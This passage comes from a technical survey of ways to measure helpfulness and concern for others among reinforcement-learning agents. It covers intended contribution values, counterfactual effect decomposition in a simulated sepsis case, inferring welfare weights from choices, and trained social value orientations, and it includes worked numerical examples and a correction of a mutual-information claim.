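Nobody reacts to the intermediate positions in the real game, because all the agents have already chosen. The program only calculates what the remaining agents' policies would do if they saw these positions. It leaves out agents that have already acted, so that the scored agent doesn't get credit for what they did for themselves.

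ICV takes its averaging over orders from the Shapley value, but its scores don't divide up a total. In a two-player game, each player's score is its effect on the other player, and excludes anything the player does for itself. This suits a measure of help, because the scores work even if one player's gain is the other's loss.

The procedure implicitly compares an agent's action with the agent's usual behaviour, because a value function applied to the position before the action already accounts for what the agent will probably do next. If a teammate always opens the door, the estimate includes the benefit of an open door beforehand, so opening it raises the estimate only slightly. ICV can therefore give a reliable helper little credit, much as standardised scores do.

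Carrying out actions separately also works badly when they depend on each other. France's army reaches Burgundy only because another French unit supports it in the same turn. If the program moves the army first, the army either fails to enter or enters without support, and neither position shows what the two orders achieve together. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about separate actions may hold only in simple environments. For other games, they reconstruct the intermediate positions from recordings by updating one agent's part of the position at a time. This is always possible in principle, but it may produce positions that could never occur in the game.

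### Value, certainty and similarity

Selmonaj and colleagues use three measures for ν.

- Value is the sum of the remaining agents' value functions, so the score shows whether an action improved their prospects.
- Certainty is high when a policy strongly favours one action. It equals log |*A*| − *H*, where |*A*| is the number of possible actions and *H* is the entropy of the policy, a standard measure of uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2, a choice among four equally likely actions has an entropy of 2 bits and a certainty of 0. If one action is sure, the certainty is 2 bits.
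- Similarity compares what two agents would do in the same place. The program puts the scored agent in another agent's position, and the other agent in its position, and compares their policies in each. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action, and subtracts the result from 1.

Only the first measure needs value functions. The method is meant to test whether certainty and similarity can replace that measure when a researcher has access only to the policies.

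A small puzzle motivates the use of certainty. Two players, P1 and P2, must both reach a star to earn a shared reward. A locked door blocks P2's path to the left, and P1 can open it by stepping on a key. Before P1 moves, P2 mostly goes down but sometimes goes left, in case the door opens. After P1 steps on the key, P2 mostly goes left.

Selmonaj and colleagues show P2's probabilities in a chart, so these numbers are invented. Suppose P2 can move in four directions and, before P1 acts, goes down with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The entropy is 0.97 bits and the certainty is 1.03. After P1 acts, P2 goes left with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1, so the entropy falls to 0.47 and the certainty rises to 1.53. If P2's expected reward also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, P1 scores +0.50 for certainty and +0.4 for value.

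The similarity score depends on what P1 would do in P2's place. If P1 would go left or down with equal probability there, whether the door is closed or open, the two agents' similarity in P2's position falls from 0.99 to 0.85 when the door opens. The score falls even though P1 has helped P2, because P2 now behaves less as P1 would.

P2 benefits from the open door because the new path leads to the star. If the key had opened other doors that led nowhere useful, P2 would have gained options without getting any closer to the reward. The example therefore counts against the popular idea that giving other agents more options is a good way to help them.

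However, P2's certainty can stay the same even when its preferred action changes completely. For example, P2 might go left with probability 0.9 before P1 acts and down with probability 0.9 afterward, perhaps because P1 opened a better path or closed the only good one. This is one reason Selmonaj and colleagues added the similarity measure.

### Foraging, tag and football

They tested the scores on trained agents in three environments. In Level-Based Foraging, three agents have to surround the same apple and pick it up at the same moment to earn a reward. In one position, an agent moves to the cell below an apple, which makes it clear to the others where to go, and their certainty and values both rise. On average over 500 episodes, the agents also tended to make one another more certain and better off.

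In the second environment, Tag, predators chase prey, and the results again cover 500 episodes. Among the prey, an agent's effects on its teammates' values roughly matched its effects on their certainty. The predators, however, made one another less certain. Selmonaj and colleagues interpret this as a benefit, because a predator that has not committed to one action can respond to the prey.

The effect of predators on prey is the clearest case in which certainty rises while value falls. As a predator approaches, the prey becomes more predictable, presumably because it flees, and its value falls. Suppose the prey moves in each of four directions with equal probability until a predator arrives from the left, and then always runs right. Its certainty has risen from 0 to the maximum of 2 bits, while its chance of escape has fallen. A researcher who could see only the policies would credit the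 predator with helping the prey.

In Google Research Football, a simulation of full matches, the agents came from an existing program called TiZero. Selmonaj and colleagues always processed the opponents first, then the teammates, then the player with the ball, instead of sampling orders, and they treated each of the first two groups as a unit. They also replaced the similarity measure with a measure of how much a player's policy changes over time. In one match, teammates made the player with the ball more decisive shortly before a goal, while opponents made it less decisive and lowered its value.

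Over 50 football episodes, neither group had a noticeable average effect on the value or certainty of the player with the ball, though that player's policy changed often. Selmonaj and colleagues interpret this to mean that the player adapts well to disturbances. But helpful and harmful effects could also cancel out in the average, as they note elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that other players made little difference.

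The agreement between certainty and value is hard to judge, because the evidence consists of plotted curves and averages. The scores are also relative, since Selmonaj and colleagues divided every average in each environment by the largest, which was only about 0.06 for foraging, 0.08 for Tag and 0.04 for football. They conclude that certainty can indicate both positive and negative contributions, and recommend using knowledge of the game to interpret it. In foraging, for example, certainty about picking up an apple is a good sign. This is sensible advice, but it means that certainty cannot replace a value function by itself, because someone still has to know which actions are good for whom.

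### Certainty is not mutual information

Selmonaj and colleagues also claim that the certainty score equals the mutual information between an agent's action and those of the agents still to act. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. It can never be negative, but certainty often falls, as it did among the predators, so the two quantities cannot be equal in general.

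Suppose P1 steps on the key half the time and otherwise stays where it is. P2 always goes left if the door opens, and chooses between left and down with equal probability if it doesn't. Someone who doesn't know what P1 did expects P2 to go left with probability 0.75 and down with probability 0.25, a distribution with an entropy of 0.81 bits.

| P1's action | P2 goes left | Entropy of P2's policy | Reduction in uncertainty | Divergence |
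|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the key | 100% | 0 | +0.81 | 0.42 |
| Stays where it is | 50% | 1 | −0.19 | 0.21 |
| Average | 75% | 0.5 | +0.31 | 0.31 |

The mutual information is the average reduction, 0.31 bits. Selmonaj and colleagues correctly derive the reduction for the one action that P1 took, but then treat it as the mutual information. If P1 stays where it is, the reduction is −0.19 bits.

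Averaging over P1's actions would not fully repair the proof, because ICV also starts from a different entropy, that of P2's policy in the earlier position. That policy need not match the 75 per cent average. If it goes left with probability 0.1, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and the changes are +0.47 and −0.53, which average −0.03.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) rewards agents during training for influencing others, using a measure that avoids the problem. The measure compares P2's policy after P1's actual action with P2's average policy over the actions P1 might have taken. The last column of the table shows this comparison as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative for any action and whose average is the mutual information. But it measures only how much P1 changed P2's behaviour, and would be just as high if P1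 had made P2's situation worse.

The certainty scores from the experiments are still valid measures of a change in certainty, but the error undermines their theoretical interpretation. Selmonaj and colleagues define an agent's "instrumental empowerment" as the highest mutual information it could achieve, and argue that the certainty score equals this when the agent's policy achieves that maximum. This equality doesn't follow without the first one.

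### What "intended" adds

Selmonaj and colleagues use "intended" in the score's name to mean something more specific than what an agent was trying to do. If P1 steps on the key at the same moment as P2 moves down, the open door doesn't affect P2's move. They argue that P1 still deserves credit for its intention to open the path, so they calculate what P2 would have done after seeing the open door.

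This is a reasonable way to separate help from luck, since P1 could not control P2's simultaneous choice. But it concerns a hypothetical effect on P2, and the value and certainty scores contain no information about why P1 stepped on the key. If P2's policy and value function are the same, a P1 that wants P2 to succeed gets the same scores as a P1 whose shortest path to the star happens to cross the key, just as kind North and selfish North had the same expected utility vector.

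The similarity score uses P1's policy only to check whether P1 and P2 would act alike in each other's place. Two agents competing for the same apple can therefore get a high score, because both would move toward it.

Selmonaj and colleagues also describe P1's behaviour in the puzzle as altruistic. But both players earn the same reward, and only if both reach the star, so a completely selfish P1 would also open the door. Evidence of altruism would require a game in which P1 gains nothing, or loses something, by opening it. "Intended" is best read as a rule about which effects to count.

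### Effects through other agents and through the environment

An action can help someone directly or by changing what others do later. If Austria supports Turkey's move into Constantinople, Turkey gains a position at once, and it may also gain because Italy gives up its attack. SBUE combines both effects in a single number. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate the two for one action in a game that has already taken place.

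The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI program recommends treatments, which a clinician can accept or override. In one simulation, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually failed. If the clinician had chosen vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 82 per cent chance of success. To explain this effect, the method adds a version of events in which only the later decisions change.

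| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they were | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

Only the agents' later decisions change between the first and second rows, so 0.374, or 45.6 per cent of the effect, goes through the clinician and the AI. Only the treatment at step 10 changes between the second and third rows, so the remaining 0.446, or 54.4 per cent, goes through the patient's condition. The two parts add up to the total because the middle row cancels out.

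However, the percentages depend on which change comes first. Suppose that giving vasopressors first, while keeping the later decisions as they were, would have succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The total effect would still be 0.82, but the patient's condition would account for 0.20 of it and the agents for 0.62, or 76 per cent instead of 45.6. The difference comes from cases in which vasopressors work only with the right treatment afterwards, just as the ladder-holder is useful only with the picker. The Shapley value treats the two orders equally by averaging them.

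Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI. They suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen the AI's responses might bear 73.5 per cent of the blame. The remaining 26.5 per cent goes through the AI's later decisions. They also divide the environment's part among the patient's later states, according to how much each would reduce uncertainty about the result. In this case, knowing how the patient would have been at step 13 removes almost all the uncertainty.

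They tested the division of the effect between agents on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, each of which would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When the AI's and the clinician's parts were measured separately, their sum differed from the combined effect by as much as 95 per cent, while the Shapley values always added up to it. The clinician's share shrank to zero as the simulated clinician came to trust the AI completely, as one would expect of a clinician who no longer intervenes.

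In a second environment, a language model acts as a planner and tells two trained agents which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. Triantafyllou and colleagues forced one of the agents to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. Yet the planner's share of the effect was zero. Its instructions change nothing by themselves, and the method holds the other agents' actions fixed when it tests the planner's contribution, so the agent that carries out the new instruction gets all the credit.

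This rule makes the method poorly suited to assigning credit for conversation. In Communicate Out of Prison, prison sentences depend only on the final announcements. If the politician's first message leads to a helpful reply and then to an alliance, the method would assign the whole effect to the announcements and none to the reply.

The method can otherwise be applied to games in which each player has its own payoff, because the researcher chooses the outcome to explain. In Diplomacy, that outcome could be Turkey's result alone, so the researcher does not have to add Turkey's gains to Italy's losses.

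It requires a strong assumption about chance. Suppose ventilation and vasopressors each save half of all patients. The same half might survive under either treatment, in which case vasopressors would have saved nobody who died on ventilation, or the treatments might save opposite halves, in which case vasopressors would have saved all of them. Success rates alone cannot distinguish these cases. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume "noise monotonicity", which in this example means that luck that is better for a patient under one treatment is never worse under the other. Under this assumption, the same half survives with either treatment. In general, the assumption requires an ordering of the possible outcomes. They repeated the sepsis experiment with five other randomly chosen orderings and reached similar conclusions, but they assumed noise monotonicity in every test.

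Like MACIE, ICV and SBUE, this method traces consequences forward from an action. It can show that Austria's support helped Turkey mainly by discouraging Italy, but not what caused Austria to choose that support. Austria may not have expected Italy to react. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose combining their method with existing ways of assigning blame, which separately assess what each agent could have predicted when it acted.

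## Inferring how much an agent weighs others from its choices

The methods described so far start from an action and estimate its effects. A researcher can also work backwards, from the actions an agent picks to the concern for others that would make it pick them. This requires a model of choice. The simplest one gives agent *i* a welfare weight *w*ⱼ for every other agent *j* and assumes that it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

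*u*ᵢ(*a*) + Σ *w*ⱼ · *u*ⱼ(*a*)

where the sum runs over the other agents. A weight of 0 means that the agent is indifferent to the other's utility, and a weight of 1 means that it counts that utility as much as its own. With a negative weight, it prefers the other to do badly. Selfish North has a weight of 0 for South, and kind North has a weight of 1. List-reading North doesn't fit the model, although a researcher who assumed the model could often find a weight that matches its choices anyway.

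Only the differences between two actions matter for a choice between them. Compared with the hostile message, the politician's friendly message was worth 9 years to the politician and 16 to the simple-person, and cost the con-artist 17. According to the model, the politician sends the friendly message if

9 + 16 · *w*(simple-person) − 17 · *w*(con-artist) > 0

| Politician's motive | *w*(simple-person) | *w*(con-artist) | Sum |
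|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | +9 |
| Maximises the total | 1 | 1 | +8 |
| Ally of the simple-person | 1 | 0 | +25 |
| Enemy of the con-artist | 0 | −1 | +26 |
| Ally of the con-artist | 0 | 1 | −8 |

GPT-4 always chose the friendly message, which rules out the last motive but none of the others. If both weights can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the friendly message is the right choice for 88 per cent of the combinations. In the instructions Orner and colleagues wrote, the selfish politician prefers simple, nice partners because it finds them more predictable, so it has a reason to help the simple-person even if it doesn't care about them.

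### When the weights make no difference

In some games, even a complete record of an agent's choices says almost nothing about its weights. Suppose two players always receive the same payoff *u*, like the two players who had to reach the star together. The first player then maximises

*u* + *w* · *u* = (1 + *w*) · *u*

For any weight above −1, the multiplier is positive, so the ranking of actions is the same as for a selfish player. P1 therefore opens the door for P2 whether P1 is kind, selfish, or even somewhat spiteful. With more players, the same holds as long as the weights add up to more than −1.

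In a two-player zero-sum game, when one player receives *u*, the other receives −*u*, so a player who gives the other's payoff weight *w* maximises (1 − *w*) · *u*. Every weight below 1 ranks the player's options the same way. For example, a chess player who cares about the opponent's result nine-tenths as much as their own should play the same moves as one who wants the opponent to do badly.

Diplomacy allows a researcher to learn more, but not everything. The seven results add up to 1, so if Austria gives all six other powers a weight of 0.9, it maximises

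*u*(Austria) + 0.9 · (1 − *u*(Austria)) = 0.1 · *u*(Austria) + 0.9

and plays just like a selfish Austria. Equal concern for everyone leaves no trace in its moves. Favouritism does, but only up to a point. An Austria with a weight of 1/2 for Turkey and 0 for the rest ranks all actions in the same order as one with a weight of 1/3 for Turkey and −1/3 for the rest. Its orders could show that it favours Turkey over Italy, but could never show whether it is fond of Turkey or dislikes everyone else.

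An agent's choices therefore reveal how much it weighs another party only when their interests partly diverge. If an action is better for both, the agent should take it at any weight of 0 or more. If the action is worse for the agent but better for the other party, the agent should take it only if its weight on that party is above some positive threshold, so the choice shows which side of the threshold the weight is on.

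### What costly help reveals

Suppose helping costs the agent *c* and gives the other party *b*, both positive. The agent helps if *w* · *b* − *c* is above zero, that is, if

*w* > *c*/*b*

If the agent refuses to help, its weight is below *c*/*b*, and at exactly *c*/*b* it is indifferent. A single choice therefore bounds the weight, and several choices with different costs and benefits can bracket it.

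North and South provide such a series. If South advances with probability *p*, North loses 2 − 4*p* by supporting South, and South gains 2 + 4*p*.

| Chance that South advances | Cost to North | Benefit to South | Supporting implies a weight above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If North supports South when the chance is 0.25 or more and holds when it is 0.10 or less, the weight it gives South lies between 0.33 and 0.67. When the chance is above 0.50, North itself gains from supporting South, so it would hold only if that weight were negative.

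The bound can be very loose. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, train agents in a game called Escape Room. With five agents, at least three must pull a lever at once to open a door, and each pull costs 1 point. Every agent at the door then earns 10. Suppose two agents are pulling, two are at the door, and the fifth has to decide. Pulling costs it 1 point and gives the others 20 in total, so it will pull whether the weight it puts on each of them is just over 0.05 or much higher.

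Refusing to pull can be equally uninformative. If the fifth agent thinks there is only a 1 in 20 chance that exactly two others will pull and the remaining two will be at the door, the expected benefit of pulling falls from 20 to 1, and the required weight rises to 1. An agent with a weight of 0.5 will leave the lever alone because it doubts that the others will do their parts.

### Other reasons for costly help

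In this test, *c* is the agent's net loss from helping, including later consequences. If Austria helps Turkey today and expects a favour in return, its net loss is smaller than its immediate loss. Suppose Austria loses 1 by helping, Turkey gains 3, and Austria has an even chance of receiving a return favour worth 3, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 2.7. The expected return is 1.35, more than Austria loses, so a selfish agent will help. Reputation has the same effect through third parties, since Russia may see Austria keep its word to Turkey and decide to trust Austria too. A researcher who leaves out these later gains will mistake self-interest for concern for others.

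Anonymous encounters that happen only once would remove both motives, but the games in this research are usually long. Observers can also mistake other behaviour for repayment. Mohamed and colleagues trained some Escape Room agents using a running record of everyone's estimated returns, which reduced an agent's reward for further gains when it had been ahead of the others. Over many episodes, the agents then shared the lever fairly evenly, as if they were taking turns. But their policies had no access to the record, and the agents weren't coordinating who should pull next. In one group of five, each agent pulled at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If they decided independently, exactly three would pull in 18 per cent of episodes, which is the share that the researchers observed.

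An agent's mistaken beliefs can also distort the inferred weight, because the agent compares its weight with the cost and benefit it expects, which may differ from the true ones. Selfish North supported South because of a mistaken belief, at a true cost of 1 and benefit of 3. A researcher who used these figures would infer a weight above 0.33, although North's weight is 0.

An agent can also be wrong about what the other party wants. A kind neighbour who waters a cactus every day has a positive weight but is wrong about what cacti need. Mohamed and colleagues note in their review of the psychology of empathy that people are prone to such errors because they assume that others share their preferences and adjust too little from their own point of view. A researcher inferring the weight can make the same mistake. If a gift costs 1 and the researcher values it at 2, the test gives a weight above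 0.5. But if the recipient values it at 10 and the giver knows this, the weight may be as low as 0.1.

### Fitting weights to many choices

In psychology, a person's social value orientation is their preference for how to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes people who maximise their own outcome from those who are competitive (maximising their lead over others), prosocial (maximising the total) or altruistic (maximising what others get). In the welfare-weight model, the first three orientations correspond to weights of 0, −1 and 1, and altruism corresponds to a weight so large that the agent's own payoff hardly counts.

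Interdependence theory describes the same idea as a change to the payoff table. The rules of the game set a "given matrix", and each player's preferences turn it into an "effective matrix", which determines the player's choice. With a weight of 1, supporting gives North 10 if South advances and 4 if South waits, and holding gives 2 and 4. With a weight of −1, supporting gives −2 and −4, and holding gives 2 and 0, so a competitive North holds whether South advances or waits.

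A researcher can express the orientation as an angle whose tangent is the welfare weight, so that 0° is selfish and 45° weighs self and other equally. Suppose a person can either keep 100 and give a stranger 50, or keep 85 and give the stranger 85. If they choose the equal division, they give up 15 so that the stranger gets 35 more, which implies a weight above 0.43, or an angle above 23°. More choices of this kind narrow the range.

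Real choices are rarely consistent enough to bracket a weight perfectly. A common remedy is to assume that better options are only more likely, for example

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*β* · (*w* · *b* − *c*)])

where *β* measures how consistently the agent follows its preferences. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high *β* it never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent helps 73 per cent of the time when help costs 1 and gives 3. This fits a weight of 0.5 with *β* = 2, but also a weight of 1 with *β* = 0.5. A second set of choices separates the two. If the agent helps only 27 per cent of the time when the cost rises to 2, *β* must be 2 and the weight 0.5.

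More data does not help if the payoffs never vary independently. In a common-payoff game, we can infer only the product *β* · (1 + *w*) from the choices, so a kind agent that often makes mistakes is indistinguishable from a selfish agent that makes fewer.

People seem to reason backwards from actions in a similar way. Mohamed and colleagues describe cognitive science research on "inverse planning", which models how an observer infers a person's goals and desires by assuming that the person plans sensibly. For example, an observer might think that an agent is equally likely to have a weight of 0 or 1, with *β* equal to 1. If the agent loses 1 to help another gain 3, the probability that its weight is 1 rises from 50 to 77 per cent. If the agent instead gains 1 from giving the same help, the probability rises only to 57 per cent. Help that leaves the agent worse off is stronger evidence that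 it cares about others, but after one instance there is still a fair chance that the agent is selfish and made a mistake.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same logic to agents that act over many steps and infers a reward function from their behaviour. One version trains a program to predict the agent's action in each state, treats the program's scores as estimates of total future reward, and calculates the immediate rewards from them. If an action has a score of 9 and leads to a state whose best action has a score of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9, the inferred immediate reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

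Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of them differ only in scale. If the researcher doubles all of Turkey's inferred rewards, Turkey's choices stay the same, but the welfare weight that explains Austria's treatment of Turkey falls by half. The weight is therefore meaningful only after the researcher has decided how to compare the two players' utilities.

### Agents with a known social value orientation

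Researchers usually can't check an inferred weight because they don't know the true one. Agents that someone has deliberately trained to care about others offer a way around this. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, introduced social value orientation to this kind of training. They calculate a "reward angle" from the average reward of the other agents and the agent's own reward, and give each agent a target angle. The agent then maximises

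*r*ᵢ − *λ* · | target angle − observed angle |, with observed angle = arctan(others' average reward / *r*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is its own reward and *λ* sets how much the target matters.

An agent with a target angle of 45° wants its reward to equal the others' average, so the angle is not a welfare weight. If everyone has 4 and the others then rise to 8, the observed angle moves from 45° to 63° and the agent's utility falls, although its own reward has not changed. If the others fall behind instead, the agent wants them to catch up. A researcher who fitted a single weight would find it positive in some situations and negative in others.

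The agents played two games in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only if the players leave some in each patch. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. The table gives results for populations in which all 30 agents had the same target. An equality of 1 means everyone earned the same, and 0 means one agent got everything.

| Target angle | HarvestPatch, total reward | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total reward | Cleanup, equality |
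|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° (prosocial) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In Cleanup, prosocial populations earned hardly more in total than selfish ones, so anyone who judged them by total earnings would have missed the difference. McKee and colleagues had chosen the *λ* that gave the best results among altruists, which may have been too low for a target of 45° to have much effect.

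The altruists' preferences are even harder to infer from their choices. They all had the same target, but most of them served the group while a few collected most of the rewards. McKee and colleagues suggest that the agents couldn't all leave the apples to others, so a minority ended up taking them against their own preferences. An observer would call most of the agents generous but would wrongly call these few selfish.

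Mixed populations gave more encouraging results. McKee and colleagues took one successful population per game, with targets averaging 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. Agents with higher targets left more of the last apples in a patch uneaten, cleaned more of the river, and started cleaning while more apples were still in view. Their observed reward angles were higher too, though generally below the targets, so the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. The fitted slopes were 1.51 in HarvestPatch and 2.08 in Cleanup. If both angles are in the same unit, a 10° difference between two agents' targets corresponds to a difference in observed angle of about 15° in HarvestPatch and 21° in Cleanup.

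An observer could therefore use behaviour to rank these agents roughly by their concern for others, but taking the observed angles at face value would understate most agents' concern and exaggerate the differences between them. McKee and colleagues already knew the targets and measured how well the targets predicted behaviour, in two populations they had picked from the successful ones. They did not try to infer the targets from behaviour.

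### Learning what another agent wants

The reward angle requires the agents to know one another's rewards. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed this requirement by having the learning agent infer the other's rewards from its behaviour. The learner then maximises a weighted average of its own reward and the inferred one,

*s* · (own reward) + (1 − *s*) · (other's inferred reward)

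where *s* is a "selfishness" between 0 and 1. The implied welfare weight is (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is 0.25 if *s* is 0.8 and 1 if *s* is 0.5. But *s* depends on how well both agents expect to do, so it changes during the game. There is no single weight for an observer to find.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) keeps this objective but infers the other agent's rewards differently. It assumes that the other agent resembles the learner but may want different things. An "Imagination Network" alters the scene that the other agent sees, and a copy of the learner's own value function evaluates the altered scene. The network is trained to change the scene as little as possible while making the learner's preferred action in it match what the other agent did. If the learner likes green pellets and the other agent likes red ones, the network learns to swap the colours. A person can look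 at the altered scene and see what the learner takes the other agent to want. Using the learner's own value function also puts both agents' rewards on a similar scale.

In two of the test games, a closed door keeps the other agent, or one of its pellets, out of reach, and only the learner can open it, by pressing a button. The learner loses 1 point for pressing the button, but it also loses 1 point for every ordinary step without a reward, so it may lose points only because of the detour. If a three-step detour frees one pellet worth 10 points to the other agent, opening the door implies that the learner gives the other agent's reward a weight above 0.3.

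In one of the results, an agent's mistaken belief looks like indifference. In the second door game, the older sympathetic agent opened the door less often than the EMOTE agents. Senadeera and colleagues traced this to its mistaken inference that the other agent disliked the door being opened. An observer who knew only the true benefit would have concluded that this agent cared less, but it was following the same rule for weighing the other's rewards, with worse information about what they were.

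EMOTE infers from behaviour how much the other agent values pellets, open doors and being harmed, but not how much either agent cares about the other. To infer that, a second observer would have to watch the learner and estimate its changing selfishness, which Senadeera and colleagues did not attempt.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues give their agents an even simpler way to estimate others' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate what reward it would have received in the others' place. These estimates are accurate if all agents value the same events equally, as they did in the main experiments.

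These estimates enter one of three social preferences. The first is benevolence, which adds the others' average outcome, multiplied by a number α, to the agent's own reward. With five agents, an α of 1 corresponds to a weight of about 0.25 for each of the other four. The second sets a ratio between the agent's own outcome and the others' average through an angle. The third, inequity aversion, penalises the agent for being behind others or ahead of them. For two players with outcomes *x*₁ and *x*₂, the first player maximises

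*x*₁ − α · max(*x*₂ − *x*₁, 0) − β · max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0)

where α and β here set the two penalties. When the player is ahead, this equals (1 − β) · *x*₁ + β · *x*₂, and its welfare weight is β/(1 − β) for any β below 1. When it is behind, the weight is −α/(1 + α). With β = 0.5 and α = 1, the same player has a weight of 1 while winning and −0.5 while losing. Someone who observed it only while it was winning would consider it a model of kindness.

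Agents trained this way learned to pull the lever in Escape Room and to clean the river in a version of Cleanup, which agents trained only on their own reward rarely or never did. In these games, giving up reward to help others was a reasonable sign of a social preference. The results from Commons Harvest, in which seven agents have to leave some apples unpicked so that more grow back, were harder to interpret. Mohamed and colleagues included a control group in which they only rescaled each agent's own reward, so these agents used no information about the others.

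| Agents | Total reward | Reward of the poorest agent | Average step at which they ate apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 211 | 28 | 46 |
| Own reward, rescaled (control) | 302 | 31 | 108 |
| Benevolent, using their own reward model | 416 | 9 | 195 |
| Benevolent, given the true rewards | 657 | 1 | 195 |

Agents may delay eating apples for their own benefit. The control agents gave zero weight to everyone else, yet they waited more than twice as long as ordinary selfish agents, and their poorest member did better than the poorest in either benevolent group. Rescaling may have helped them learn that leaving apples uneaten gives them more to eat later, as well as benefiting others. Mohamed and colleagues therefore warn against treating high welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation.

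In a further test, two of the five Cleanup agents got 2 points per apple instead of 1. An agent that judges others by its own rewards can't detect this difference. But agents that received the true rewards didn't act on it either, and the two types ate about the same number of apples in every group. An observer could not have told from the division of apples which agents knew what the others wanted.

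Mohamed and colleagues did not try to infer their agents' weights from behaviour, but their games would suit such a test. A researcher could train some Escape Room agents with a hidden weight of 0.25 for each of the others and some with 0.5, then vary the penalty for pulling the lever. When two others are pulling and two are waiting at the door, agents with a weight of 0.25 should stop pulling once the penalty exceeds 5, and agents with a weight of 0.5 once it exceeds 10. The researcher would have to train new agents at each penalty, because a trained policy doesn't respond to a penalty that was absent from its training.

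Some of these agents, however, may have no true weight. In one version of the method, the others' estimated outcomes affect training but never enter the agent's reward or value function. Training makes an action more likely if the others then do better than expected. Benevolent agents of this type reached 15.7 of a possible 17 points in Escape Room, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that the training rule does not maximise any fixed objective. An observer who examined such an agent's value function would find only estimates of the agent's own reward. Its choices could still fit a positive weight, because training favoured actions that were good for others.

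## Testing whether another's benefit caused the choice

When Austria helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople, Orner and colleagues' computed explanation is that Austria's orders are friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy. Turkey's gain may be real, but the researchers did not test whether the policy network used anything like that gain when it chose the orders.

At least four causes would produce the same support.

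- **Austria's own return.** If Italy takes Constantinople, it may become strong enough to threaten Austria, so Austria would support anyone who stood in Italy's way.
- **A learned habit.** The people whose games the network first imitated may often have given this support in similar positions, and later training may have had no reason to remove it.
- **An accompanying feature.** The network may respond to an Italian fleet near Constantinople. Turkey needs help when such a fleet is there, so the response coincides with Turkey's gain without depending on it.
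- **Turkey's gain.** The network may estimate how much the support improves Turkey's prospects and choose it for that reason.

The consequences of the order are the same in all four cases, so following them further forward, as Triantafyllou and colleagues do, can't distinguish between them. The training procedure is more informative because it ranked Austria's candidate orders only by their value to Austria, which makes the first cause the most likely. Still, a reward influences which policy an agent learns, and the policy may respond to something else.

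### A helper that follows a lamp

A machine can press a button that gives its partner a meal. The machine loses 1 point each time it presses, and the partner gains 3 points if it is hungry and none if it is full. A lamp is lit whenever the partner is hungry. During training, the machine's reward is the sum of both payoffs, so pressing earns 2 points when the lamp is lit and −1 when it is dark. The machine learns to press when the lamp is lit.

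An experimenter can now change the meal, the lamp or the training.

| Change | Lamp | Value of the meal to the partner | Machine presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lit | 3 | Yes |
| Worthless meal, same policy | Lit | 0 | Yes |
| Broken lamp, same policy | Dark | 3 | No |
| Worthless meal, retrained policy | Lit | 0 | No |

The machine acquired its policy because of the benefit to its partner, but only the lamp makes a difference when it chooses. "It presses because this helps its partner" therefore correctly explains the training but not what the trained machine responds to.

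In the second row, pressing doesn't show that the machine is indifferent to its partner's welfare if it has only the lamp to go by. A machine that did respond to its partner's welfare would press too, because it couldn't know that the meal was worthless. The experimenter therefore has to make the change visible, perhaps by showing the machine a partner with a full plate, and the machine must have learned what a full plate means.

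Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) discuss a real case of this kind in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In the video game CoinRun, an agent must avoid obstacles and collect a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. Researchers found that an agent trained on such levels learned to run to the right end and ignored the coin when they moved it elsewhere. An agent trained with coins in many places did pursue the coin. Both agents were rewarded for collecting the coin, but it guided only the second agent's choices.

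### Three interventions

Researchers can change the other party's payoff, change how the network represents the other's prospects, or train the agent again without the other's reward.

The first intervention must leave the agent's own payoff unchanged. Suppose North gives South's payoff a weight of 0.5, and supporting South lowers North's payoff by 1 and raises South's by 3. North supports South, but stops if South's gain falls to 1. A selfish North holds in both cases. A change in behaviour is good evidence that the choice depends on South's gain, provided that North expects South to act as before. If South now has less reason to advance, even a selfish North may change its choice. An unchanged choice is weaker evidence that South's gain doesn't matter, since a North with a weight of 2 would also keep supporting South.

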